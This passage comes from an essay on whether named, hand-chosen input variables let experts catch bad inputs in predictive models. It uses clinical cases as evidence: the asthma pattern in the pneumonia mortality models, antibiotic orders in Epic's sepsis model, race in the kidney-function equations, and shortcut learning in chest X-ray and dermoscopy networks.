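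Reviewers of clinical models do not always consider expert judgement the better way to choose variables. *Prognostic models for surgical-site infection in gastrointestinal surgery* reports "substantial methodological concerns" about how variables were chosen for most of its 23 models. It lists stepwise selection, used for 12 models, expert opinion alone, used for three, and univariable significance, used for two. There are good reasons to distrust an expert's unsupported opinion, but researchers have little encouragement to spend time on it when their field counts it as a defect.

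All these figures share a weakness. Software can only select from the list it is given, and someone may already have removed the worst candidates. The reviews mostly count what happened afterwards, so their low figures for expert choice are compatible with a good deal of earlier deliberation, at least where people compiled the list for the study. Deliberation is less likely where a study took every column in an existing database.

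The many papers that give no method leave even more room for doubt. *Variable selection methods were poorly reported but rarely misused* (2021) examined 488 observational studies published in five leading medical journals between 2017 and 2019. Researchers chose variables using prior knowledge in 36% of the studies and using the data in 16%, while the method was unclear in 48%. The true share that used prior knowledge could therefore be anywhere from 36% to 84%, depending on how many of the unclear studies did.

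People in data science tend to neglect documentation, apparently because explaining takes time away from exploring, according to the *1st CHI 2019 Workshop on Human-Centered Study of Data Science Work Practices*. Documentation was also often thin in the 2008 epidemiology papers, where only 41 of the 83 that relied on prior knowledge cited any references for it.

### What a name leaves for later readers

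A list of named variables can be useful even when a model's developers chose them without deliberation, because somebody else may read it. Collins, Mallett and colleagues (2011), in *Developing risk prediction models for type 2 diabetes*, reviewed 39 studies that had considered between four and 64 candidate predictors. Eight studies used univariable screening, and the selection procedure was unclear in ten. The resulting models mostly use predictors a doctor would expect, such as age, body mass index, waist size and family history of diabetes.

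A few of the variables are odder, such as reluctance to use a bicycle for transport, which appears in a Dutch model from 1997. Reluctance may well be a sign of poor health in a country where most people cycle, but in a city where hardly anyone does, it would probably reflect traffic more than health. Any doctor there who read the list could spot the problem in a few seconds and leave the item out or refit the model, even if the Dutch team had not thought about it.

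Another model, developed on data from a drug trial in Britain, Ireland and the Nordic countries, uses each patient's assigned treatment group in the trial as an input. Ordinary patients have no such group, although some may take the same drugs, so a reader could question this input too from its name alone.

People who read the model later may therefore have provided much of the protection, but only if they had the authority to change something.

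### Data scientists at work

Interviews can give some evidence of what people think about while they look at a table of columns, which counts of published papers cannot. Interviews with 21 data science professionals, published in 2019, produced a scale of five ways to treat data: as given, captured, curated, designed or created. At one end, people take a column as they find it, and at the other they make the data themselves. The interviewees had developed an intuitive sense of their data and shaped it. That takes judgement, but a person can use that judgement purely to make a model more accurate.

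Ethical questions came up quickly when Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues watched people explore an unfamiliar table of data for *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022). The eleven industry practitioners who completed the study received records of about 650 pupils at Portuguese secondary schools. They had to predict school performance so that teachers could direct extra tutoring to the pupils who needed it. They worked on the task for 30 to 60 minutes before an hour-long interview, in which they explained their thinking aloud.

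The columns included "father's job" and "mother's job". One participant, who had worked as a teacher, worried that teachers judge pupils differently if the parents are well educated. The participant said this concern came "more from my personal experience as a teacher" than from machine learning. This is very close to the informal safety review that the argument describes, because a named column prompted someone who knew the field to question what the data recorded. The question went beyond accuracy because, if teachers' expectations influence the marks, a model that predicts marks will partly predict those expectations.

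Nine of the 11 participants assumed that sex was a sensitive input. Seven of these nine tried to make the model fair simply by removing or ignoring sensitive columns such as sex or address, and none of the seven considered whether the remaining columns might act as proxies. Deng and colleagues point out that removing sensitive inputs can make outcomes more unequal. Seeing the names of the inputs therefore led participants to deliberate and change their models, but the changes did not necessarily make the models better.

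Several participants recognized the limits of their knowledge. One wanted to consult education and legal experts before building any model. Another, in Sweden, said that data sets there do not usually record race, and wanted an expert's view on which columns might introduce bias. A separate survey suggests why such conversations may not happen in ordinary work. Asked what they do when a fairness problem arises, 14 of the 24 people who answered said they would look for the fastest available solution.

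The study probably overstates how much people deliberate. Deng and colleagues recruited practitioners who had already faced fairness problems at work, chose a data set with several sensitive columns, and told everyone to think about fairness. The study shows that named inputs can start the right kind of discussion, but not how often they did so for developers who had a deadline and no such instructions.

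### When software proposes the variables

A developer may also be given a list of variables generated by software. *Human-AI Collaboration in Data Science* (2019) describes such software as part of a wider effort to automate data science. The software can generate hundreds of variables in a couple of minutes for a table that might take a person a couple of days.

People and programs produce different kinds of variables, as well as different numbers of them. From a table of heights and weights, a person might compute body mass index because doctors use it, while a program might compute the square root of height, or the difference between each person's weight and the group average. *Towards Feature Engineering with Human and AI's Knowledge* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to introduce an experiment in which 14 practitioners chose among variables of both kinds.

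Zhu and colleagues offered participants 99 ready-made variables for predicting how many Olympic medals each country would win. Ten came from highly rated solutions on the competition site Kaggle, and the researchers kept only variables that their creators had justified and explained. The other 89 came from software that added outside data, such as a country's population and GDP, and then combined columns. A label showed whether a person or a program had created each variable. Participants could test as many combinations as they liked.

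Thirteen of the 14 participants ended up with variables from both sources. They tried about eight combinations on average, and their final scores ranged from 0.780 to 0.871. Seven participants used the label mainly to organise their tests. Four others based their choice on it, because they trusted variables made by people. One of these four believed that the human creators "have likely conducted in-depth domain research". The researchers had not told participants how they collected the variables, so this participant relied on an assumption that somebody else had deliberated over them.

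The clarity of a variable's meaning also had a large effect on whether participants adopted it. The instructions asked for the best-performing set and did not mention relevance, so people apparently prefer inputs they can understand even without being asked to, which is encouraging.

Participants had little time to understand the variables, though. The average session lasted about 46 minutes, which would have allowed 28 seconds per variable even if a participant had spent all of it reading the list. The software described every variable in plain words. From a description such as "the average medals won by each country over the period", a reader could learn how the program computed the number, but still had to work out whether a model should use it.

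### Indifference before deep learning

Long before 2012, many people had stopped asking why an input works. Jones (2018), in *How We Became Instrumentalists (Again)*, traces this attitude through applied statistics from the 1950s onward. An instrumentalist, in this sense, judges a model by how useful its predictions are and cares little whether it describes the process behind the data. Jones places the early work at the edges of academia, in corporate and government laboratories with funding from the military and intelligence agencies. Researchers there trained programs to read the numbers printed on cheques and tried to train them to find tanks in reconnaissance photographs.

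The engineers called this work pattern recognition. By the late 1960s, according to Jones, most of them cared little whether a neural network resembled human thought as long as it classified things correctly. They chose inputs by hand, often because computers were small. According to a 1968 survey of the field, real problems needed "somewhat undignified and haphazard manipulation", including feature extraction, before the standard methods would work. Choosing inputs for these reasons is very different from reviewing whether they are relevant.

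Soviet researchers reached a similar position in the 1960s and 1970s. Vladimir Vapnik, who worked at the Institute for Control Science of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, later contrasted the older approach of trying to understand how the data arose with methods that were "just looking for a function that explains the data best". He and like-minded colleagues adopted these methods after finding that the older approach failed when there were very many variables. By 1977, Breiman was also arguing against cutting down the number of variables, while working on problems such as predicting air pollution in Los Angeles and identifying ships for intelligence agencies.

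Speech recognition went through the same change at IBM. In *History Can Help Us Chart AI’s Future*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Xiaochang Li describes how researchers there abandoned elaborate representations of linguistic knowledge in the 1970s and predicted the most likely sequence of words from large amounts of text. Fred Jelinek, who directed the speech group, defended the method in 1987 by saying that an aeroplane does not flap its wings. The group got about 100 million words from an unusual source. During a federal antitrust case that lasted from 1969 to 1982, IBM employed a warehouse full of keypunch operators to put more than 100,000 pages of testimony onto punched cards.

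Li writes that this success directly triggered a shift to data-driven methods in machine vision, bioinformatics and other fields. If so, deep learning researchers inherited their indifference from users of methods several decades older. The change at IBM was also incomplete. Researchers had given up much of the theory, but they kept designing the inputs to speech systems by hand until the 2010s.

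Most of this history concerns photographs and sound, where there was little informal review to lose. But with a table of patient data, even an indifferent researcher who let a stepwise procedure choose the inputs, as many did, still got a list on which a colleague might notice the bicycle.

Jones also describes an older reluctance that people did overcome. A generation ago, a serious objection to using neural networks was that nobody could follow how they worked. In the 1990s, statisticians showed that combining many models gave much better predictions, though Breiman and a colleague conceded that the result was "almost inscrutable". The entry that won the Netflix Prize in 2009, a contest to predict how people would rate films, combined many models this way. Jones argues that the revival of neural networks around 2012 depended on this earlier acceptance of models that people could not read.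 Many of the combined models still took named variables as inputs, so their users were still listing the inputs some years after they had given up following the calculation.

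## Clinical models built on named variables

If reviewing a model's inputs catches bad ones, it should do so in medicine, where the list of inputs can be short and the people choosing them have treated patients. In the 1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that low-risk patients could recover at home. Doctors approved every input, but several of the resulting models still associated asthma with a lower risk of death.

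### Forty-six inputs for pneumonia

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. The database held more than 250 clinical findings, and clinical experts kept 46, including asthma, that had a "known or postulated association with mortality". *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) adds that an emergency doctor would typically know all the chosen findings when deciding whether to admit a patient.

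This selection meets all four conditions for a safety review. People decided which findings to include, they knew the disease, they asked about relevance as well as accuracy, and the models never received the 200 or so excluded findings.

The experts also divided continuous measurements, such as the level of sodium in the blood, into clinically meaningful ranges. It is unclear whether the age bands were chosen for clinical reasons. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, credit medical experts with bands such as 64 to 68 and 69 to 72, but Cooper and colleagues wrote in 1997 that these bands were convenient because each contained about the same number of patients. A later reader could easily mistake the boundary at 69 for a medical judgement.

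The team trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. One program produced if-then rules, such as "if a patient's systolic blood pressure is below 60, the patient is at high risk." Its rule sets contained 204 rules on average. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the team took this rule to the doctors at the next project meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but after some thought they said the pattern was probably real. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early. Hospitals treated them aggressively, often in intensive care, and this worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

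Asthmatic patients in the records did rarely die, but they survived because of the treatment they received. Using that pattern to decide whom to send home would have been dangerous because it would have deprived them of that treatment.

Cooper and colleagues studied only hospital patients, so they had to assume that anyone with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. They stated this assumption, which fails here, and knew it was not ideal. A trial that sent patients home at random would have been unethical, and they planned further work with data that included outpatients. They understood the general weakness, but apparently nobody connected it with asthma while choosing the inputs.

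Neither the 1995 nor the 1997 paper mentions the asthma rule. The story comes from later accounts by Caruana, who worked on the project. The doctors' explanation was a judgement made in a meeting. The pattern is better supported, because Caruana and colleagues found it again in the same data two decades later.

Approving asthma as an input was reasonable, because asthma matters in pneumonia. The problem was the direction of its effect, which nobody could see until a model had been fitted. To predict it, the experts would have had to ask how each condition had changed the treatment patients received. That question is harder than whether the condition is relevant, and five minutes per input would not leave much time for it.

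The same research programme did keep some bad inputs out. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, had each patient's hospital bill and length of stay. Using these as inputs would probably have raised the test score, since sicker patients tend to stay longer and cost more, but the researchers left them out because nobody knows either figure when a patient arrives. Instead, they trained a network to predict both figures alongside the medical outcome, which helped it form better internal features.

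This is a documented case of deliberation stopping leakage. The variable names made it easy, because anyone can see that a patient's "length of stay" isn't known until after the prediction is made. A problem with "asthma" can't be spotted from the name alone.

### Why the neural network stayed on the shelf

The most accurate pneumonia model was a neural network, but the team decided not to use it on patients. Caruana and colleagues report that it had an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability. That looks like a lot of accuracy to give up for safety.

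The 2005 paper reports matching figures, but the gap is less impressive there. The figures come from a different group of 2,287 patients, some of them treated at home, and the models predicted severe complications and certain intensive-care admissions as well as death. Logistic regression scored 0.83 when trained on 1,200 patients but only 0.77 when trained on 1,601. More data should not make a model worse, and Cooper and colleagues suspected their method of selecting variables, which combined univariable screening with stepwise selection. The network's lead was only about 0.04 with 1,200 patients, and about 0.02 on the data set with 14,199 patients.

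The team could have repaired the network's treatment of asthma, for instance by retraining it without the asthmatic patients. According to Caruana and colleagues, they held back because they could not tell what else it had learned by inspecting it. If pregnant women with pneumonia had also received especially aggressive care, for example, the network might recommend sending them home.

The researchers preferred logistic regression, which had learned the same error about asthma. In that model, the error was a negative weight on a named variable, and a person could set the weight to zero or make it positive.

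This story provides little evidence about end-to-end training, though people often tell it as a warning about neural networks. The network received the same hand-chosen variables as the other models, and the experts' review of those inputs did not protect any of the models. Logistic regression and the rules differed from the network in that people could read the resulting models.

### A readable model finds more

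Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a generalized additive model, a type of readable model that statisticians developed in the 1980s. It replaces each weight in a weighted sum with a curve:

s = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

Here f₁ might be the curve for age, which can stay flat until 50 and then climb, a shape that a single weight cannot represent. The version used for pneumonia also adds terms of the form fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) for a few pairs of variables that matter in combination. A person can view each pair term as a heat map.

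The program first fits the single-variable curves, building them from many small decision trees. It then looks for pairs of variables that would reduce the remaining errors. For pneumonia it kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, so the model consists of 46 curves and 10 maps, few enough for a doctor to read them all.

The formula p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ) converts the score s to a probability of death. A score of −2.2 means a risk of about 10%, close to the average in these data. A temperature above 41.5°C adds at least one point, and one point raises a 10% risk to about 23%. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting a term's curve does not change their average score.

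The additive model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest. These differences are small, but using a readable model did not reduce accuracy here.

The asthma curve again misleadingly showed a lower risk of death, as did the curves for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, earlier and more aggressive treatment, though they say this needs further investigation. The 1990s team had missed the lung disease and chest pain patterns. According to Caruana's 2017 account, they missed the one for chest pain because the rule program had produced no rule about it. Reading a model reveals only what that model has learned, and another model trained on the same patients may contain errors that the first does not show.

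Chest pain also shows how much a review depends on how variables are named. The variable is "history of chest pain" in the 2015 list but "pleuritic chest pain" in the 1997 list, meaning a sharp pain when breathing that can be a symptom of the pneumonia itself. If these are the same column, as they seem to be, a doctor reading the newer name would be judging the wrong fact. An old heart complaint might well bring someone to hospital sooner, but a symptom of the current infection needs a different explanation.

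The curve for heart rate was also odd, with no patients between 40 and 120 beats per minute. Caruana and colleagues worked out that the database recorded both normal and unmeasured values as zero, which applied to 91% of patients. They call this a surprising discovery, but a note under the list of variables in the 1997 paper had already explained the coding, and Caruana was an author of both papers. Documentation evidently doesn't help much once people stop consulting it, but the odd curve was hard to ignore.

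Caruana argues against removing a variable when people find a bad pattern involving it. The pattern comes from how the hospitals treated people, and other inputs can partly stand in for the missing variable. Wheezing and chronic lung disease, both on the pneumonia list, would presumably carry some of the information about asthma. Caruana thinks it is safer to leave asthma in, look at the curve the model learns for it, and then correct that curve by hand. There are now special tools for doing this.

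Whether the curve needs correcting depends on how the model will be used. A hospital deciding which patients to send home should correct it, but an insurer forecasting deaths under existing care should not, because asthmatic patients with pneumonia do die less often under that care. Experts who review a list of inputs without knowing the model's intended use cannot tell whether the curve needs correcting.

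In the slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana, a prominent advocate of readable models, goes further and tells developers to begin with every available input and skip variable selection. The review then takes place entirely after training, so developers who follow this advice give up the step that proponents of the safety argument want to defend.

Caruana told the North Carolina Medical Journal in 2024 that every model trained on medical data has learned about half a dozen things that are wrong for its intended use. This is an expert's impression rather than a count, but if it is even roughly right, many errors have gotten through even though people chose the inputs.

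### Four thousand terms

Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of going home. It used 3,956 variables, including laboratory results, summaries of doctors' notes and details of earlier stays. They trained it on 195,901 patients and tested it on 100,823. Its AUC was 0.783, equal to that of the best uninterpretable method and higher than logistic regression's 0.752.

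The model had 4,456 terms, including those for pairs of variables, and the paper acknowledges that experts cannot examine so many carefully. It shows the six terms that raised the predicted risk most for each of three patients. These 18 terms are 0.4% of the total. The paper also discusses the effect of age separately.

The explanations for individual patients make sense. The model gave one patient a 93% chance of returning to hospital, mainly because of 40 previous stays, 19 of them in the past year. For another patient with a similar risk, drugs used in aggressive chemotherapy contributed most to the prediction. A doctor could check either explanation against the patient's history in a minute or two.

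This is a good way to examine a prediction but a poor way to search for something like the asthma error. When terms are sorted by how much they raise a patient's risk, a term that wrongly lowers the risk falls to the bottom of the list. Ranking terms by importance might not reveal the error either, because an error about a rare condition may have little effect on overall accuracy. Someone would have to suspect the problem already or happen to look at an affected patient.

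Names also become less reliable at this scale. For the third patient, who had an ordinary risk, the paper describes the term "malignant adenomatous neoplasm" as a benign abdominal tumour, although malignant means the opposite of benign. This may be a writing error or a problem with the label, but it went unnoticed even though the researchers had picked out only 18 terms to discuss.

### Antibiotics as a warning of sepsis

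Early warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is useful because prompt treatment saves lives. In 2018, the health-records company Epic released a model that scored hospital patients for sepsis risk every 15 minutes. It was a logistic regression on named variables, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

The inputs included antibiotic orders. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so an order does predict sepsis, but it is also a sign that the doctor already suspects what the alert is meant to flag. Such an input can make a model more accurate without giving staff any new information.

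Epic's definition of sepsis could have made this worse. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, Epic based the definition on treatment and care. If treatment helps define the outcome and is also an input, a model can do well in the developer's own tests partly by using treatment to predict treatment.

Researchers at the University of Michigan used diagnostic criteria from public health agencies instead. Across 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, the model's AUC was 0.63. It missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising an alert for 18% of all patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives an AUC range of 0.47 to 0.83 for external tests at different hospitals, with the lowest slightly worse than guessing.

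A later study tested more directly whether the model was following the doctors. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than a coin toss when it could use only data from before patients with sepsis had received treatments or medical tests. This is strong evidence that, at least in that hospital, much of the model's apparent skill came from the actions of staff who were already worried.

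Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, list antibiotics, the definition of sepsis and the difficulty of moving a model between hospitals as possible causes of the poor results. Nobody has published how much each contributed.

Still, the name of this input is as clear a warning as "calls from collections office" would be. The model reached hundreds of hospitals with the input included. The developers may have discussed it and decided the extra accuracy was worth it, or they may never have raised the question.

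Epic replaced the model in 2022 with one based on gradient boosting, which is harder to interpret. Wong and colleagues compared the two on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The old model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and the new one's from 0.82 to 0.92. When they counted only predictions made before doctors had ordered antibiotics or relevant tests, the new model's AUC still ranged from 0.80 to 0.90.

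So the less readable model was better at giving doctors information they had not already acted on. The comparison does not isolate the effect of readability, because each hospital had adjusted the new model to its own patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* lists medication among the new model's inputs, so Epic did not simply remove treatment from the list. Medicines can indicate a patient's other illnesses, and excluding them all might have lost useful information.

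False alarms remain common with the new model. At a setting that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the old model.

### A tumour signature that measured size

Hand-designed image descriptors offer even less protection, because their names describe a calculation rather than a fact about the patient. In 2014, a team led by Hugo Aerts published a "signature" of four descriptors calculated from CT scans. It predicted survival in people with lung or head and neck cancer. Three of the four descriptors were supposed to capture the tumour's brightness and texture. Many researchers hoped such measurements would reveal differences between tumours that doctors could not see.

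Welch, McIntosh and colleagues (2019), in *Vulnerabilities of radiomic signature development*, tested this by shuffling the brightness values inside each tumour, which destroys all texture but leaves the outline and the number of points unchanged. They measured accuracy with the concordance index, roughly the chance that a model gives the higher risk to whichever of two patients dies first. A model built on the four descriptors scored 0.64 on the original scans. On the shuffled scans, it scored 0.64 for head and neck cancer and 0.60 for lung cancer.

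Tumour volume alone also scored 0.64, and three of the four descriptors were closely correlated with it, so the signature mostly measured size. For example, the descriptor called "energy" adds up the squared brightness of every point in the tumour. A larger tumour has more points and therefore usually a larger sum.

Tumour size is a sensible predictor of survival, so this shortcut was not dangerous. But doctors could already measure size, and anyone who relied on the signature for information about texture would have been misled. An expert reading the formula for the energy feature might have noticed that it depends on volume. A name like "grey-level nonuniformity" suggests texture, so readers are less likely to check whether that feature also depends on volume. Networks trained directly on scans have failed more seriously, and they have no such formulas for an expert to read.

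### Race as an input and race left out

Kidney specialists got a named input removed, but only long after it had come into use. Laboratories estimate kidney function from the amount of creatinine, a waste product of muscle, in the blood. A widely used equation from 2009 multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. Its developers included this multiplier because Black participants in their data had higher creatinine than others with the same measured kidney function. Researchers often attributed the difference to muscle mass.

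The multiplier could delay treatment. In the United States, a patient can start accruing waiting time for a kidney transplant when estimated function falls to 20. Someone with an estimate of 18 before the adjustment would qualify, but multiplying by 1.159 raises it to 20.9, above the cutoff. Anyone could work this out with a calculator, and students, doctors and patients did so. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, 2020), a critique of race adjustments across medicine, included the equation. In 2021, a task force of the two main American kidney organizations recommended a new equation without race.

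Because race was a named input, outsiders had something specific to object to. The developers had considered race and kept it, so deliberation at the design stage did not prevent its use. An earlier version of the equation had included race since 1999, and the objection prevailed only after more than 20 years and a wider change in how doctors thought about race.

Removing the race multiplier also introduced errors. Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, found that the old equation typically overestimated Black patients' kidney function by 3.7 units, on a scale where a healthy young adult has about 100. Deleting the multiplier would have underestimated it by 7.1. They therefore refitted the whole equation without race, and the new version underestimated kidney function by 3.6 for Black patients and overestimated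 it by 3.9 for everyone else. Whether that is an improvement depends partly on which errors do more harm, which can't be determined from accuracy alone.

In another case, a model's developers had left race out from the start. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that American health systems used to offer extra help to patients with complex needs. The program took in age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, so anyone checking its inputs for race would have been reassured.

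The program predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and the health systems used that prediction to measure how much help the patient needed. But less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. They therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. Among patients with scores just high enough for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

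The model predicted cost accurately for both groups, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. The harm came from choosing cost as the target, which a review of inputs does not cover. Obermeyer and colleagues could detect the harm only because the hospital's records included each patient's race. They then worked with the manufacturer to change the target to a combination of cost and health, which reduced the disparity by 84% without adding race to the inputs.

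## Medical models trained on raw scans and records

Anyone could confirm that the care-management program left out race by reading its list of inputs, but a model trained on X-rays has no such list. To judge whether end-to-end training removed a useful check from medicine, one has to find out what the model relied on and ask whether a doctor would have rejected it had it been listed as an input. A doctor would almost certainly have rejected what some well-studied models relied on.

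### What older programs looked for

People who wrote early programs for medical images often had to decide which objects the program should look for, a choice the designers of SIFT never faced. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, describes the M1000 ImageChecker, which American regulators approved in 1998 for breast cancer screening. Its programmers made it search for clusters of at least three bright spots, which may be tiny calcium deposits, and for groups of lines spreading from a common point, which may indicate a mass. Programs for skin lesions copied the checklists that dermatologists use.

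A radiologist could read those two rules and dispute them, and neither rule refers to the hospital or the scanner. So end-to-end training did remove an opportunity for review in medical imaging, at least where programmers had built in a doctor's criteria. Other hand-designed systems, such as the 2014 tumour signature, offered much less opportunity for review.

According to DeGrave, most medical image systems now use neural networks. Much of the evidence about their shortcuts comes from chest X-rays taken before 2021, so the models studied are old, but researchers have examined them unusually closely.

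### Recognising the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a standard image network on chest X-rays and tested it at hospitals that had supplied no training data. They used 158,323 X-rays from three American sources, and the share showing pneumonia differed greatly from source to source.

| Source | X-rays | With pneumonia | Share |
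|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai Hospital | 42,396 | 14,515 | 34.2% |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 1,353 | 1.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 39 | 1.0% |

Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable scanners, which staff use for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays also counted pneumonia as present even if the radiologist's report mentioned it only as a possibility.

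A classifier that scored X-rays only by hospital would give every Mount Sinai X-ray a high score and every NIH X-ray a low one. Across the two collections, 15,868 X-rays show pneumonia, and 91.5% of these are from Mount Sinai. Of the 138,648 that don't show it, 79.9% are from NIH. Given a random pair of X-rays, one with pneumonia and one without, the classifier would rank them correctly when the pneumonia case is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH, which has probability 0.915 × 0.799 = 0.731. The two would tie when both are from the same hospital, which has probability 0.184 + 0.068 = 0.252. Counting ties as half, the AUC would be 0.731 + 0.126 = 0.857.

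Zech and colleagues ranked their test X-rays by hospital alone and got an AUC of 0.861 for detecting pneumonia. Their neural network, trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH, scored 0.931 on the same mixture. Within a single hospital, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, the network scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai, 0.733 at NIH and 0.815 at Indiana.

The figure of 0.931 therefore greatly overstated how well the network could read an X-ray. Combining the two hospitals did not necessarily make the network worse, since networks trained at one hospital did no better at Indiana, scoring 0.725 when trained at NIH and 0.756 when trained at Mount Sinai. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so all of its figures are imprecise.

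A second experiment gives better evidence that the network relied on which hospital an image came from. Zech and colleagues drew samples of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 at Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, it scored 0.899 on new patients from the same two hospitals and 0.641 at Indiana. The researchers had changed only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. The gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is far too large to be chance, even with so few cases at Indiana.

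A network trained to recognise which hospital an image came from was correct for 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place near the patient's body to show left and right, which looks different at different hospitals. Covering the token would not have hidden the hospital, because other parts of the image also identified it. When the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Differences in scanning, processing or file compression may have left traces across the whole image.

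A column headed "hospital" would be easy to reject in a tool meant for other hospitals, because a new hospital would have no value to enter in it. The decision is harder if the tool will run only at Mount Sinai and NIH, because pneumonia was more common among Mount Sinai's patients and a doctor there would reasonably take that into account. As with asthma in the older pneumonia models, whether the input is acceptable depends on how people will use the prediction.

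### Traces of a doctor's suspicion

A hospital that trains a model only on its own patients can still have this problem. Mount Sinai's wards and its emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network correctly identified the department in all 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, at 41.1% compared with 32.8% in the emergency department. The emergency department's images were also stored with the colours inverted, so that air looked white. Zech and colleagues write that they noticed these differences only after going through the images by hand. Anyone who compared a few images could have seen the inversion, but training the network didn't require anyone to inspect them.

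A doctor might well approve a column headed "portable scanner", since it indicates how ill the patient is. But it also reflects a decision by staff who had already examined the patient. Epic's sepsis model used antibiotic orders, which have the same defect, even though they were plainly named. Zech and colleagues point out that a model using such signs may even do well at new hospitals, because staff there follow the same practices. An external test could then miss the problem.

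The direction of the X-ray beam is a related clue. Staff normally take a chest X-ray from back to front, but from front to back when a patient is too sick to move. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a pneumonia model trained not to depend on the beam's direction. It did better than an ordinary model on data from outside hospitals. Here the shortcut did reduce accuracy elsewhere, and the developers could remove it because they already knew to look for it.

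Treatment can leave more obvious traces. A pneumothorax is air trapped around the lung, and doctors often treat it by inserting a chest tube. Many of the NIH X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" show the tube, so Zech and colleagues warned in 2018 that a network might learn to detect tubes and miss patients who had not been treated yet. DeGrave reports that later researchers compared groups of patients and found systems that did rely on chest tubes. As a named variable, "chest tube in place" would be about as hard to defend as "calls from collections office", because any chest doctor would know that it is useless for finding untreated patients.

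In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Julia Winkler and colleagues at the University of Heidelberg tested how gentian violet, a dye used to mark the skin for surgery, affected a melanoma network that already had approval as a medical device in Europe. They compared the network's output before and after someone applied the ink to the skin. The ink raised the melanoma scores of harmless moles, and the network raised significantly more false alarms, according to Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019).

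Because the mole was the same in both pictures, this is more direct evidence than a drop in accuracy at another hospital. A dermatologist asked to approve "ink on the skin" as an input would probably have objected that a colleague adds the ink after deciding the mole needs attention.

Once a shortcut has been identified, other developers can discuss it much as they would a named variable. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images*, a later study, deliberately kept pictures with surgical markings. Its developers knew of the earlier finding but thought it mattered less for their task, because every lesion in their data was a melanoma that needed removal. They accepted a theoretical risk that doctors had outlined the more suspicious-looking lesions. Their decision may have been wrong, but readers can assess the reasons for it.

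### Two sources, two diagnoses

In 2020, many research groups trained networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays and reported nearly perfect results. They often took the COVID-19 X-rays from one collection and the rest from another, so a network could use any consistent difference between the collections to tell the two groups apart.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a model. Their COVID-19 images came from a public collection of 408 X-rays, many cropped from scientific papers, and their images without COVID-19 came from the NIH collection. The model's AUC was 0.992 on held-out images from the same sources but 0.76 on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, so it lost about half its advantage over guessing. When they trained on the Spanish images and tested on the first set, the AUC fell from 0.995 to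 0.70, even though the Spanish images with and without COVID-19 came from the same region.

The gap could have arisen because papers tend to print X-rays with clear signs of disease, while some Spanish patients had tested positive without any visible signs. To rule this out, DeGrave and colleagues counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted evidence of COVID-19, but the gap remained.

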